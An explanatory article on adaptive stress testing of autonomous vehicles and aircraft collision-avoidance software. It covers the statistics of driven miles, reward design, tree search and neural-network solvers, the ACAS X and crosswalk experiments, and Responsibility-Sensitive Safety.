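# Adaptive stress testing of autonomous vehicles with learned classifiers of critical states

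## Why driving systems are tested by searching for failures

Serious failures are too rare in ordinary driving for engineers to learn much by waiting for them, so they turned to methods that search for failures. One of these is adaptive stress testing. A tester runs an autonomous vehicle's driving software in a computer simulation, and a learning algorithm chooses what happens around the vehicle, such as when another car brakes or how much noise a sensor reading contains. Over many runs, the algorithm learns which choices bring the vehicle closer to a crash. Some researchers direct the search with a second model, trained on human labels or recorded failures, that scores how dangerous each moment of a run is.

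### Driven miles as evidence

The obvious way to judge drivers is by their driving record, and the simplest record to analyze is one without a crash. Suppose a car has the same small probability *p* of crashing in every mile, independently of the other miles. The probability that it completes *n* miles without a crash is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is almost exactly e^(−*pn*) for small *p*. The 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the value of *p* at which a crash-free record has a 5% probability. Solving e^(−*pn*) = 0.05 gives *pn* ≈ 3, so the bound is about 3/*n*. To show with 95% confidence that a car crashes less than once in 100 million miles, a company must drive it about 300 million miles without a crash. If the car crashes once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n* and the required distance to about 470 million miles.

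*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018), from the AI company DeepMind, gives a lower figure of at least 1/ε trials to establish a failure rate below ε, which here means 100 million miles. This is a minimum because a car that averages one crash per 100 million miles still has a 37% chance of covering that distance without one.

Very roughly one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. The test fleets of the day would have taken decades or centuries to drive that far. Paddock said in the trade magazine *Automotive Fleet* that no developer had then logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles,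 and thought that even ten million would not support statistical conclusions about safety.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% fewer, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Injury crashes are common enough that a gap this wide would show up within ten million miles, so for injuries Paddock was too pessimistic. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, made its own count of crashes that a person would typically report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in these crashes at 68% over about 50 million driverless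 miles between 2021 and 2024. That figure is based on 64 crashes, and the results vary by city, from 76% fewer crashes per mile in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

Waymo gives no separate figure for fatal crashes because it has not yet driven far enough for a difference from human drivers to reach statistical significance. Even if there had been no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the 3/*n* rule would give an upper bound of about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles, close to the human rate.

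The arithmetic also holds only if the car stays the same, but the car changes. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026), Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, cautions that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so the car on the road today may differ from the one that drove many of those miles. Waymo answers that safety researchers commonly pool versions of a technology, that splitting the miles would weaken the statistics, and that it assesses every new release by other methods before putting it on the road. This answer is reasonable, but it means that even a company with Waymo's record cannot rely on mileage to show that a new release is safe.

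Miles on one kind of road are also weak evidence about another. Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets because the company has few freeway miles so far. On 5 November 2026, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280 in San Francisco. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the company's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard and barred them, citing repeated incursions into zones where construction crews were working. Similar incidents had occurred in May, and according to Sataua the company had taken corrective action after them. Waymo, which then paused driverless freeway rides in its other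 markets too, says the construction-zone encounters caused no collisions or injuries. If so, a tester who counted only crashes would have missed them.

### From random driving to search

Testers can simulate a construction closure instead of waiting to encounter one on the road. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) reviewed 86 papers in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems*. They call validation by mileage infeasible and the number of possible driving scenarios virtually infinite, and they attribute much of the interest in virtual testing to these problems. Testers who use simulation still have to choose which scenarios to run.

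Running simulations at random does not help much. Driving 300 million miles at 60 miles an hour takes five million hours, or about 570 years. A thousand simulators running at the speed of real traffic would need seven months to test one version of the software, and nearly all of the driving would be uneventful. Uesato and colleagues measured how many random runs it takes to find a failure in a much easier problem. They trained five agents to drive in a racing simulator, counted any collision with a wall as a failure, and chose the shape of the track at random. The median agent needed about 1,000 runs to produce one failure, and the most reliable needed about 2,700. Software fit for a public road fails far less often than that. The alternative is to choose the situations deliberately and use the outcome of each run to choose the next.

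### The parts of a search

In one example, a car drives in the middle lane of a three-lane highway at 30 metres per second, with a truck ahead of it and one car in each of the lanes beside it. A *simulator* is the program that tracks all four vehicles and computes where each will be one time step later, say half a second. The *system under test* is the driving software that controls the middle car, which researchers call the *ego vehicle*. A *disturbance* is anything the tester controls at a time step, such as the truck braking, the car on the left cutting in, or the ego vehicle's radar overestimating the gap ahead by two metres. The vehicles' positions and speeds at one instant form a *state*, and the sequence of states and disturbances in one simulated run is a *trajectory*.

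A *failure* is a state that the tester has defined as unacceptable, usually a collision. The definition matters because a tester who counted only collisions would have passed all three cars on Route 101. The car industry's safety standards, which Zhang and colleagues follow, use the word more narrowly to mean that a system stops behaving as intended because of a fault in it. A car can crash without such a fault when its software does what its designers specified, but in a situation they didn't anticipate.

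Even this small highway has far too many possible trajectories to test them all. If each of the three surrounding vehicles has five possible manoeuvres, there are 125 combinations at every step. Ten seconds of driving is 20 steps, which gives about 10^42 possible sequences.

Most searches treat the driving software as a *black box*. The tester feeds it inputs and watches how the car responds, without reading the code or the internal signals. Black-box testing therefore works on software of any design, including neural networks and a supplier's closed product. However, because the tester cannot inspect the software for faults, finding them requires running it, often many thousands of times.

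To let an algorithm make the choices, researchers usually describe the problem as a *Markov decision process*. This is a mathematical model of repeated choice that specifies the possible states, the actions available in each, the probabilities of the states that may follow an action, and a number, the *reward*, that the algorithm receives at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In work on teaching cars to drive, the car chooses the actions, but in testing the tester chooses them as disturbances, and the ego vehicle is part of the surroundings that react. The model holds only approximately because driving software often has a memory, for instance of a motorcycle that has just disappeared behind a truck. Positions and speeds alone then do not determine what the ego vehicle will do next, and a black-box tester cannot see the software's memory.

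A *policy* is a rule that assigns a disturbance to each state, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding a policy that collects a high total reward by trial and error. Many of these methods work through *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a given state is a learned estimate of the total future reward from taking that action there and choosing well afterwards. Suppose the reward is 1 for a collision and 0 for everything else. The Q-value is then the estimated chance that the run will end in a collision. If it stands at 0.30 for the left-hand car cutting in now and at 0.02 for that car staying in its lane, the policy makes the car cut in. After each step the algorithm moves its estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the best Q-value in the state that followed. Knowledge of a collision thus spreads backwards, over many runs, to the moments that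 led up to it. (Most algorithms also shrink later rewards by a fixed factor per step, so that an early crash is worth more than a late one.)

A good driving system rarely crashes, so with this reward the algorithm may go through thousands of runs in which every reward is zero, and it learns nothing from them. Testers therefore often add a *heuristic*, a hand-written score that guides the search. For example, the score might rise as the distance to the car ahead shrinks, which gives the algorithm useful feedback from its first run. But a gap of five metres is normal in a traffic jam and very dangerous at 30 metres per second, and the score doesn't account for a car on the left that is about to cut in. A programmer can adjust the formula for each such case but will still miss some.

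A *classifier* is a model that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, or to score how strongly an input belongs to one. In the highway example, it could take the positions and speeds of all four vehicles and return a number between 0 for safe and 1 for dangerous. The tester could use this score to reward the search for reaching a threatening arrangement of cars well before any collision. The tester could also save simulation time by abandoning runs that score as safe and devoting more runs to moments that score as dangerous.

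### Any failure, the failure rate, or the likeliest failure

People search for failures for different purposes, and a method that serves one may be useless for another. Suppose the software on the three-lane highway has two weaknesses. Its car hits the truck if the truck brakes hard while other cars occupy both neighbouring lanes. One particular trajectory of this kind has a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in normal traffic. The car also crashes if all three other vehicles swerve towards it in the same half-second, which has a 1 in 10 billion chance.

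*Falsification* aims to find any failure at all. It treats "this car does not crash" as a claim and looks for one counterexample, so any crash counts equally. This suits debugging, where an engineer needs a concrete failure to repair. If the search finds nothing, the tester learns little, because a failure may lie where the algorithm did not look. Research has still concentrated on producing counterexamples. In *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 practitioners at a car maker. Four of them proposed open questions about testing, and a group of five then rated the questions for importance and urgency. The two highest-rated questions, at 4.4 out of 5, concerned software in which one learned model handles the whole driving task. One asked how this design changes testing, and the other asked how anyone can argue that the testing is complete. The researchers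 found 16 studies relevant to the question about design, all mainly about generating dangerous scenarios, four of them by reinforcement learning. They found one study relevant to completeness. The five raters gave 4.2 to the question of how far to trust the simulator, on which every failure found in simulation depends.

Estimating the *failure rate* means adding up the probabilities of all trajectories that end in failure. Uesato and colleagues call this risk estimation and require the estimate to be, with high probability, within a chosen factor of the true rate. Regulators and insurers need this number, as do companies choosing between two releases. The tester must know how often each situation occurs in real traffic. A tester who runs dangerous situations on purpose must also use importance sampling, which reweights the results to correct for this.

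The *most likely failure* is the trajectory with the highest probability among all those that end in failure. Here that is the braking truck. Searching for it leads engineers to a crash that traffic could plausibly produce, rather than to the three simultaneous swerves, which they might fairly dismiss. But its probability is a poor estimate of the total risk. If the software also fails on a million other trajectories, each with a chance of one in a billion, those add up to 1 in 1,000, ten times the probability of the truck crash. Adaptive stress testing, in its original form, looks for the most likely failure.

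## How adaptive stress testing finds likely failures

Adaptive stress testing began with aircraft. Large airliners must carry a system that monitors nearby traffic and tells the pilot to climb or descend when a collision threatens. In the 2010s the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, was developing ACAS X to replace a system in service since 1993. Near mid-air collisions were so rare in simulation that collecting a useful set of examples by random sampling would have taken an enormous number of runs. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2015 conference paper by Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, instead used reinforcement learning to search for the most likely near mid-air collisions.

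In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020) later set out the general mathematics and extended the method to compare two systems. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) had already applied the method to cars in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, first presented in 2018. They tested a simulated car approaching a crosswalk. Their search controlled the pedestrians and the car's sensor errors, whereas the aircraft search had controlled the pilots.

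### The search loop

The *solver* is the algorithm that chooses the disturbances and learns from the reward. It controls the simulator through three commands. *Initialise* starts a run by returning every vehicle to its starting position and speed. The solver then picks a disturbance, such as the truck on the three-lane highway braking hard, and issues *Step*. The simulator applies the disturbance, lets the driving software react, and advances by one time step. It returns the probability of that disturbance, whether a failure has occurred and, in most versions, how close the run came to one. *IsTerminal* checks whether the run is over, either because a failure has occurred or time has run out.

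After each step, a reward function turns the simulator's output into a single number. The solver uses these numbers to update its estimates of which disturbances lead to high rewards, then returns to *Initialise* and repeats the process, usually thousands of times.

The solver has to control everything random in the simulation, so that the same disturbances from the same starting point always produce the same run and an engineer can replay a crash exactly. The driving software must also respond the same way to the same inputs. If it makes random choices, the tester must be able to make those choices repeatable.

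### The objective and the reward

Write *s*ₜ for the state at step *t* and *x*ₜ for the disturbance the solver chooses there. The *disturbance model* p(*x*ₜ | *s*ₜ) gives the probability of that disturbance in that state. The tester has to supply this model, from expert judgement or from data. If disturbances at different steps are independent once the state is known, the probability of a whole run is the product of the probabilities of its steps. Adaptive stress testing looks for the disturbances that

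maximise p(*x*₀ | *s*₀) × p(*x*₁ | *s*₁) × … × p(*x*ₙ₋₁ | *s*ₙ₋₁), subject to *s*ₙ being a failure.

Probability belongs in the objective because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a tester can almost always produce a failure, for instance by making an oncoming car swerve across the centre line at the last moment. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020) add in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper bound on the probability of any other. The bound applies to each failure individually, not to their combined probability, and it holds only if the solver has found the most likely failure.

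Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, whereas the objective is a product. Logarithms convert one into the other, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and a larger product always has a larger logarithm. The standard reward has three parts:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| The run has ended in a failure | A fixed bonus, zero or more |
| The run has ended without a failure | Minus the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing |
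| The run is still going | The logarithm of the disturbance's probability |

As an example, suppose each run on the three-lane highway lasts three steps. In the crash where the truck brakes, the disturbances have probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.01, which multiply to 1 in 10,000. Their natural logarithms are −0.69, −3.91 and −4.61, which add up to −9.21. The crash where all three vehicles swerve has a probability of 1 in 10 billion, so the logarithms add up to −23.03. In a harmless run, every disturbance has a probability of 0.9, and the logarithms add up to −0.32. The table gives each run's total reward with a failure bonus of zero and three different penalties for ending without a failure.

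| Run | Probability | Sum of logs | Total, penalty 5 | Total, penalty 15 | Total, penalty 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truck brakes, crash | 0.0001 | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 | −9.21 |
| Three swerves, crash | 0.0000000001 | −23.03 | −23.03 | −23.03 | −23.03 |
| Harmless | 0.729 | −0.32 | −5.32 | −15.32 | −100.32 |

Of the two crashes, the one with the truck always scores higher, as it should. With a penalty of 5, the harmless run scores higher than both, so even a perfect solver would report that nothing goes wrong. With a penalty of 15, the truck crash scores highest. But if the engineers repair the software so that it survives the braking truck and run the search again, the harmless run scores highest and the search doesn't report the swerves. To rank every crash above every harmless run, the gap between bonus and penalty must exceed the largest difference in their sums of logs, which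 here is 22.71.

In their 2015 paper, Lee and colleagues first set the penalty to minus infinity, which guarantees a wide enough gap. But this gives all harmless runs the same score, so the search does little better than random sampling. They replaced it with a penalty that grows with the miss distance, so that a run in which two aircraft pass 600 feet apart scores better than one in which they pass 6,000 feet apart.

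With miss distance as the penalty, however, the gap between a failure and a near miss can again be too small. If a car misses a pedestrian by ten centimetres, the penalty is nearly zero and only the bonus separates this run from a crash. In the aircraft tests, the definition of failure helped. A near mid-air collision means that two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other, so any run without one has a miss distance of at least 100 feet and a penalty of at least 100. One of the failures found has a log-likelihood of about −40, so the gap was probably wide enough. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* handles this more cleanly by splitting the penalty into a large constant, which secures the gap, and an optional heuristic, such as the final distance between car and pedestrian, which guides the solver.

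Discounting shrinks later rewards, so it affects whether the total reward measures likelihood. Lee and colleagues switch it off so that every step's logarithm counts in full. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues keep a discount factor of 0.99 per step in their neural-network solver, so an unlikely disturbance at step 50 is penalized only about 60% as much as it would be at the start.

For disturbances that vary continuously, such as accelerations, p is a probability density, which can be greater than 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 has a density of about 4 at its mean, and the logarithm of 4 is positive, so a run could gain reward by lasting longer. Densities also change with the units of measurement. They can be used to rank runs of equal length, but they don't give the probability of a crash.

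### Tree search over random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with an internal memory that the testers could neither read nor set. This made searching difficult, because a search normally needs to return to an earlier state and try something else from there. Lee and colleagues solved the problem with *pseudorandom seeds*. A computer generates its "random" numbers from a formula, and a seed is the input that starts the formula, so the same seed always yields the same numbers. At each step the solver chooses a seed, and the simulator uses it to draw a disturbance from the disturbance model. To return to the state that followed seeds 17, 4 and 92, the solver restarts the simulator and enters those seeds again in the same order. The solver can therefore identify each state by its list of seeds, without access to the program's memory.

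The solver picks new seeds uniformly at random, and the simulator uses them to draw disturbances from the disturbance model, so likely disturbances are sampled more often than unlikely ones. The search improves on random sampling by keeping track of which seeds led toward likely failures.

It does this with *Monte Carlo tree search*, a method already well known from programs that play the board game Go. The root of the tree is the starting state, and each branch adds one more seed. A run starts at the root and follows existing branches until it reaches a list of seeds that the tree does not yet contain. The solver adds that list to the tree and completes the run with random seeds. It then goes back along the branches the run followed and updates the Q-value of each. In this method, a branch's Q-value is the total reward from that branch onward, averaged over all the runs that have passed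 through it.

At a state with several branches, the solver follows the one with the highest value of

Q(*s*, *x*) + *c* √( ln N(*s*) / N(*s*, *x*) ),

where N(*s*) is the number of visits to the state, N(*s*, *x*) is the number of times the solver has tried seed *x* there, and *c* sets how much it explores. Lee and colleagues set *c* to 100. Suppose a state has had 100 visits. One seed has an average reward of −300 after 40 tries, and another has an average of −350 after four. The added term is 34 for the well-tested seed and 107 for the other, giving scores of −266 and −243. The solver takes the less promising seed, because four tries are too few to dismiss it.

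There are far too many seeds to try them all. If the solver took a new one at every visit, it would never return to a good branch and build on it. *Progressive widening* limits the number of branches by adding a new seed only while the number already tried at a state *s* is below *k* N(*s*)^α. With the values in the aircraft study, *k* = 0.5 and α = 0.85, a state can have about 25 branches after 100 visits and about 320 after 2,000.

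An average is ill-suited to finding a single extreme event, because a branch that leads to one likely crash and 50 harmless runs has a poor average. Lee and colleagues therefore also record the best run seen so far, including the randomly completed parts that the tree does not store, and the solver returns that run at the end.

The method requires little of a simulator beyond a seed that the user can set, which most simulation programs allow. But the disturbances from seeds 17 and 18 are unrelated, so the solver cannot apply what it learns about one seed to another. Each seed also fixes every disturbance in a step, so if a seed produces both a useful pedestrian movement and an implausible sensor error, the solver cannot keep the movement and drop the error. AdaStress, a stress-testing package available under NASA's open-source licence, also supports gray-box simulation (the term used in its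 documentation on JuliaHub), in which the solver samples the random variables directly.

### Eighteen near-collisions in a hundred encounters

Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X in 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft. They drew the starting positions, speeds and headings from a statistical model built on radar data from all American airspace, and chose them to be realistic but likely to lead to trouble. Both aircraft carried ACAS X. The simulated pilots always obeyed its instructions, five seconds after a first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The solver controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. Each encounter lasted up to 50 one-second steps, and the solver had 2,000 runs to find a failure.

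Adaptive stress testing found a near mid-air collision in 18 of the 100 encounters. For the other 82, it is unknown whether a failure was impossible from that starting point or the solver missed it. The 18% is not a failure rate, because the solver chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near mid-air collisions. Other researchers simulated nearly six million random encounters from the same airspace model with a later version of ACAS X, and about 1 in 5,700 led to a near mid-air collision.

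The team also ran tree search and random sampling for equal computing time on the same laptop. Tree search found more failures the longer it ran, up to roughly 2,500 seconds, while random sampling found none. The earlier remark about the infinite penalty suggests that much of this advantage comes from the miss distance heuristic, which the random sampler does not use to choose its next run. Neither paper includes an experiment that separates the effect of the tree from that of the heuristic.

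Many of the failures depended on timing. In one, ACAS X instructed a pilot to climb above the other aircraft, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before the pilot responded. The pilot then climbed towards the other aircraft, which was now above, and the instruction to reverse came too late. This run has a probability density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ under the disturbance model.

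A separate test with three aircraft found 25 failures in 100 encounters. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in some encounters all three received conflicting messages. It then told all three to hold the same climb rate, so they closed in on one another without gaining vertical separation. The density was 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, far higher than in the crossing example. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it. The result is a good check on the method because the search found a real fault without using any information about the program's design.

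Other failures were due more to the simulation. In several, an aircraft flying level suddenly accelerated up or down towards another just as they were about to pass. ACAS X warns pilots of nearby traffic well before it issues any instruction, which makes such a manoeuvre less likely, but the simulated pilots did not react to these warnings. Lee and colleagues concluded that these failures are even rarer than their model predicts. A "most likely failure" is the most likely only according to the disturbance model, so a gap in the model can cause the wrong failure to rank first.

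The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in September 2018, and Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the case for certifying it.

### A neural network as the solver

For their crosswalk tests, Koren and colleagues kept tree search and added a second solver that uses deep reinforcement learning, or reinforcement learning with a neural network. The network takes in each pedestrian's position and velocity relative to the car and outputs the mean of a normal distribution for each disturbance. The solver draws the actual disturbance from that distribution, so it can try variations on its current best choice.

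After each batch of runs, the solver estimates the *advantage* of each disturbance, which is its Q-value minus the average total reward the solver expects from the same state. If the advantage is positive, the disturbance did better than usual, and the solver adjusts the network's weights to make it more probable in similar states. The training method, trust region policy optimization, limits how much each update can change the policy, because a large change based on a few lucky runs could undo earlier learning.

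Such a network can apply what it learns in one situation to similar ones. If stepping towards the car works when the pedestrian is 12 metres away, the network will tend to produce a similar step at 11 metres, whereas tree search would have to find that step again on another branch. The network can also adjust each disturbance separately, which a single seed does not allow.

However, this solver needs to read the simulator's state, which large commercial simulators may not expose, and it has to start again for every new starting position. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) addresses both problems with a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. Its inputs are the previous disturbance and the starting conditions, so it doesn't need the simulator's state. One network can cover a continuous range of situations,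 with the car starting 26 to 44 metres from the crosswalk and travelling at 8.3 to 14 metres per second.

### Distance from normal behaviour as a stand-in for probability

Both crosswalk studies replace the log-probability in the reward with a score that uses the *Mahalanobis distance*. This measures how far a disturbance lies from its expected value, in standard deviations. If a pedestrian's sideways acceleration averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres per second squared, an acceleration of 0.3 has a distance of 3. For several independent disturbances, the distance is

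M = √( (*x*₁ − μ₁)²/σ₁² + (*x*₂ − μ₂)²/σ₂² + … ),

where μ is the mean of each disturbance and σ its standard deviation. The full version also accounts for correlations between disturbances.

The distance M is zero when a pedestrian behaves exactly as expected, and any departure from that behavior incurs a penalty, so the solver cannot collect positive rewards by prolonging a run. For a single step drawn from a fixed normal distribution, M also ranks disturbances correctly by likelihood, because the logarithm of the density is −M²/2 plus a constant.

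The ranking can go wrong over several steps. Koren, Alsaif and colleagues use −log(1 + M) for each step, and Koren and Kochenderfer use −M. Both differ from −M²/2, which matters once the solver adds the steps together. For example, two crashes might each take two steps. In one, the pedestrian makes a violent movement with a distance of 4 and then none. In the other, the pedestrian makes two moderate movements with a distance of 2 each.

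| Score per step | One violent movement (4, then 0) | Two moderate movements (2, then 2) | Which scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| −M²/2, the true log-density without its constant | −8 | −4 | Moderate |
| −M | −4 | −4 | Tie |
| −log(1 + M) | −1.61 | −2.20 | Violent |

Under the normal distribution, the two moderate movements are about e⁴, or 55, times as likely as the violent one, but the reward in the original crosswalk study is higher for the violent one. A solver that maximised this reward perfectly could therefore return a crash that is not the most likely one under the study's model of pedestrians.

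### Pedestrians at a crosswalk

The car in the crosswalk study follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed and from the distance and relative speed of the vehicle ahead. The car's desired speed is 25 miles per hour (11.17 metres per second). Koren and colleagues modified the model to treat the nearest pedestrian in the road as the vehicle ahead, so the car stops for people who are crossing but ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. They say that this is not a safe design and that they wanted to see whether the search would exploit it.

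At each step the solver sets six numbers for each pedestrian: two components of acceleration and four errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. A simple filter smooths the measurements before the car uses them. In the disturbance model, pedestrians on average hold their course regardless of where the car is. Real pedestrians look at traffic, and Koren and colleagues list a more realistic model as future work.

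In scenario 1, one pedestrian starts two metres short of the middle of the near lane and walks towards it at 1.4 metres per second. In scenario 2, the pedestrian starts four metres short. In scenario 3, there are two pedestrians, one starting as in scenario 1 and the other starting five metres away on the far side and walking in the opposite direction. A run that ends without a collision receives a penalty of 10,000 plus 1,000 times the final distance between the car and the pedestrian. This is far larger than the penalty for unlikely disturbances, since even a disturbance 100 standard deviations from normal adds only 4.6 per step, or about 460 over the full 100 steps.

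Both solvers found collisions in every scenario. The table shows how many times each called the *Step* command and the reward of its best crash, where a reward closer to zero is better.

| Scenario | Calls, tree search | Calls, neural network | Network's calls as a share | Reward, tree search | Same, sensor errors set to zero | Reward, neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 491,000,000 | 800,000 | 0.16% | −131 | −71 | −62 |
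| 2 | 1,850,000 | 800,000 | 43% | −38 | −15 | −1.7 |
| 3 | 1,610,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.06% | −161 | −104 | −52 |

In scenarios 1 and 3, the neural network needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did, but in scenario 2 it needed 43%. Koren and colleagues' statement that it needed less than 1% is therefore not true of scenario 2.

Each tree-search count is the average over 100 searches multiplied by 100, which the researchers describe as the number of calls needed to have confidence in the results. They do not report multiplying the network's counts in the same way. Without the multiplication, one tree search takes an average of about 4.9 million calls in scenario 1, 18,500 in scenario 2 and 16 million in scenario 3. Compared with these figures, the network needs about one-sixth as many calls to reach a collision in scenario 1 and one-sixteenth as many in scenario 3, but about 43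 times as many in scenario 2.

Even these figures aren't directly comparable. The tree-search count stops when the solver first finds a collision, while the network's count continues until the network has settled on a solution. The evidence supports a large reduction in two of the three scenarios, but not the reduction by orders of magnitude that the study reports for all three.

The network's crashes score better than tree search's in every scenario. Part of the difference comes from sensor errors. Tree search draws its disturbances at random, so it almost never gets an error of exactly zero, and −log(1 + M) penalizes small errors heavily. An ordinary draw of six disturbances has a distance of about 2.35, which lowers the reward by about 1.2 at every step. When the researchers recalculated the tree-search rewards as if there had been no sensor errors, the network's lead in scenario 1 shrank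 from 69 points to 9. The lead remained large in scenario 3, where the network barely moved the pedestrian who was not hit. Tree search, which used one seed to control both pedestrians, made that pedestrian accelerate hard unnecessarily.

Scenario 2 exposed a flaw in the car. The network's reward of −1.7 means that the pedestrian did almost nothing unusual. At 1.4 metres per second, a pedestrian four metres from the middle of the lane reaches it in 2.9 seconds. If the car starts 35 metres from the crosswalk at 11.2 metres per second, as in the version that *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* describes, it arrives after 3.1 seconds. The car ignores the pedestrian until they enter the road, and then has too little time to stop. Koren and colleagues suggest extending the car's sensing beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the pedestrian turned towards the car and was to blame, so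 engineers have no flaw in the car to fix.

### A commercial truck in 2026

The IDM crashes easily, and for years it was unclear whether the method would work on software that a company intends to deploy. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) tests it on a commercial self-driving truck system. Another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck on a highway, and the solver adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the IDM crashed in 40.1% of runs and the commercial software crashed in none of 2,000. By the 3/*n* rule, those 2,000 runs show only that the commercial software's crash rate in this situation is below about 0.15%.

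Warner and colleagues trained a neural-network solver for 1,000 runs, with a reward much like the standard one. The trained solver then caused a collision in 94.6% of a further 300 runs, at a computing cost of about two cents per collision. The researchers treat their disturbance model as a safety specification, not a description of a real sensor. It sets the standard deviation along the road at one metre plus 2% of the distance to the other vehicle. They argue that a sensor meeting this specification should be at least as safe as the results suggest.

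In theory, once the penalty for ending a run without a collision is large enough, raising it further does not change which run is best. In preliminary trials with only 300 training runs per setting, however, it changed what the solver found. A penalty of 500 produced collisions in 45% of runs, with an average log-likelihood of −2,465. At 10,000, collisions rose to 96%, but the average log-likelihood fell to −5,360. Collisions did not rise steadily with the penalty, as a penalty of 5,000 produced fewer than one of 1,000, but the results suggest that a solver with few training runs and a large penalty will return any collision it finds, however unlikely.

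The same experiment also tested a rival method, diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative model to produce disturbances that lead to failures. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, at about 52 cents each, but they were more varied and much more likely than those found by adaptive stress testing. Their average log-likelihood was −1,491, against −2,870 for adaptive stress testing, even though adaptive stress testing is designed to find the most likely failure. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* warned in 2020 that a solver can converge on a crash that is better than any small variation of it and miss a much likelier one elsewhere.

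## Reward terms for fault and variety

The standard reward gives every collision the same bonus, regardless of who caused it or how many similar collisions the solver has already found. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) placed two cars and two pedestrians at a crosswalk like the one in the earlier study and had a tree search using this reward return 25 failures. In all 25, the lead car stopped well short of the crosswalk and a pedestrian then moved too close to the car. The car could not have prevented any of these failures, and an engineer who had watched one would learn almost nothing from the other 24.

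The easiest way to cause a collision is often to have a pedestrian walk into the car, and the miss-distance heuristic rewards every step toward the car. The penalty for unlikely disturbances doesn't help much, because the disturbance model doesn't account for the car, so walking into a stopped car is penalized no more than walking in front of a moving one. Once the solver has found such a crash, small changes to it produce more crashes with nearly the same reward.

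Corso and colleagues tried two changes to the reward. They counted a collision as a failure only if the car had driven improperly beforehand, and they added a bonus for failures that differed from those already found.

### Safe distance and proper response

Corso and colleagues judged whether the car drove improperly using Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe distances and for what each road user must do when a distance becomes unsafe. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, introduced RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They point out that no car can guarantee it will never be in a crash, since a car surrounded by others cannot escape if one of them swerves into it. Their goal is a car that never causes a crash. They start from five common-sense rules: do not hit someone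 from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For two cars moving the same way in one lane, the safe distance is

*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*ᵣ − *v*f² / 2*b*f,

or zero if this is negative. Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the front car brakes at its maximum rate *b*f while the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds, and then brakes at *b*ᵣ, the least braking the rules allow. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last term is the distance the front car covers.

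Suppose a car at 30 metres per second follows one at 25, and both brake at 0.7g, or 6.86 metres per second squared. With no response delay, the rear car needs 65.6 metres to stop and the front car 45.6, so the safe distance is about 20 metres. If the rear car instead takes one second to respond and accelerates at 0.1g during that second, it covers 30.5 metres before braking and reaches 31 metres per second. It then needs another 70 metres to stop, so the safe distance grows to about 55 metres.

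A similar formula gives the safe sideways distance. A situation is *dangerous* only when both distances are too short, because two cars side by side in neighbouring lanes are always too close lengthwise. Each driver must then make the *proper response*, which depends on which distance became too short last. If it was the lengthwise distance, the rear car must brake by at least *b*ᵣ once its response time is over, and the front car must not brake harder than *b*f. If it was the sideways distance, both cars must stop drifting towards each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if every car on a multi-lane road follows these rules, no two cars collide. When two cars collide, at least one of them has departed from its proper response and is responsible.

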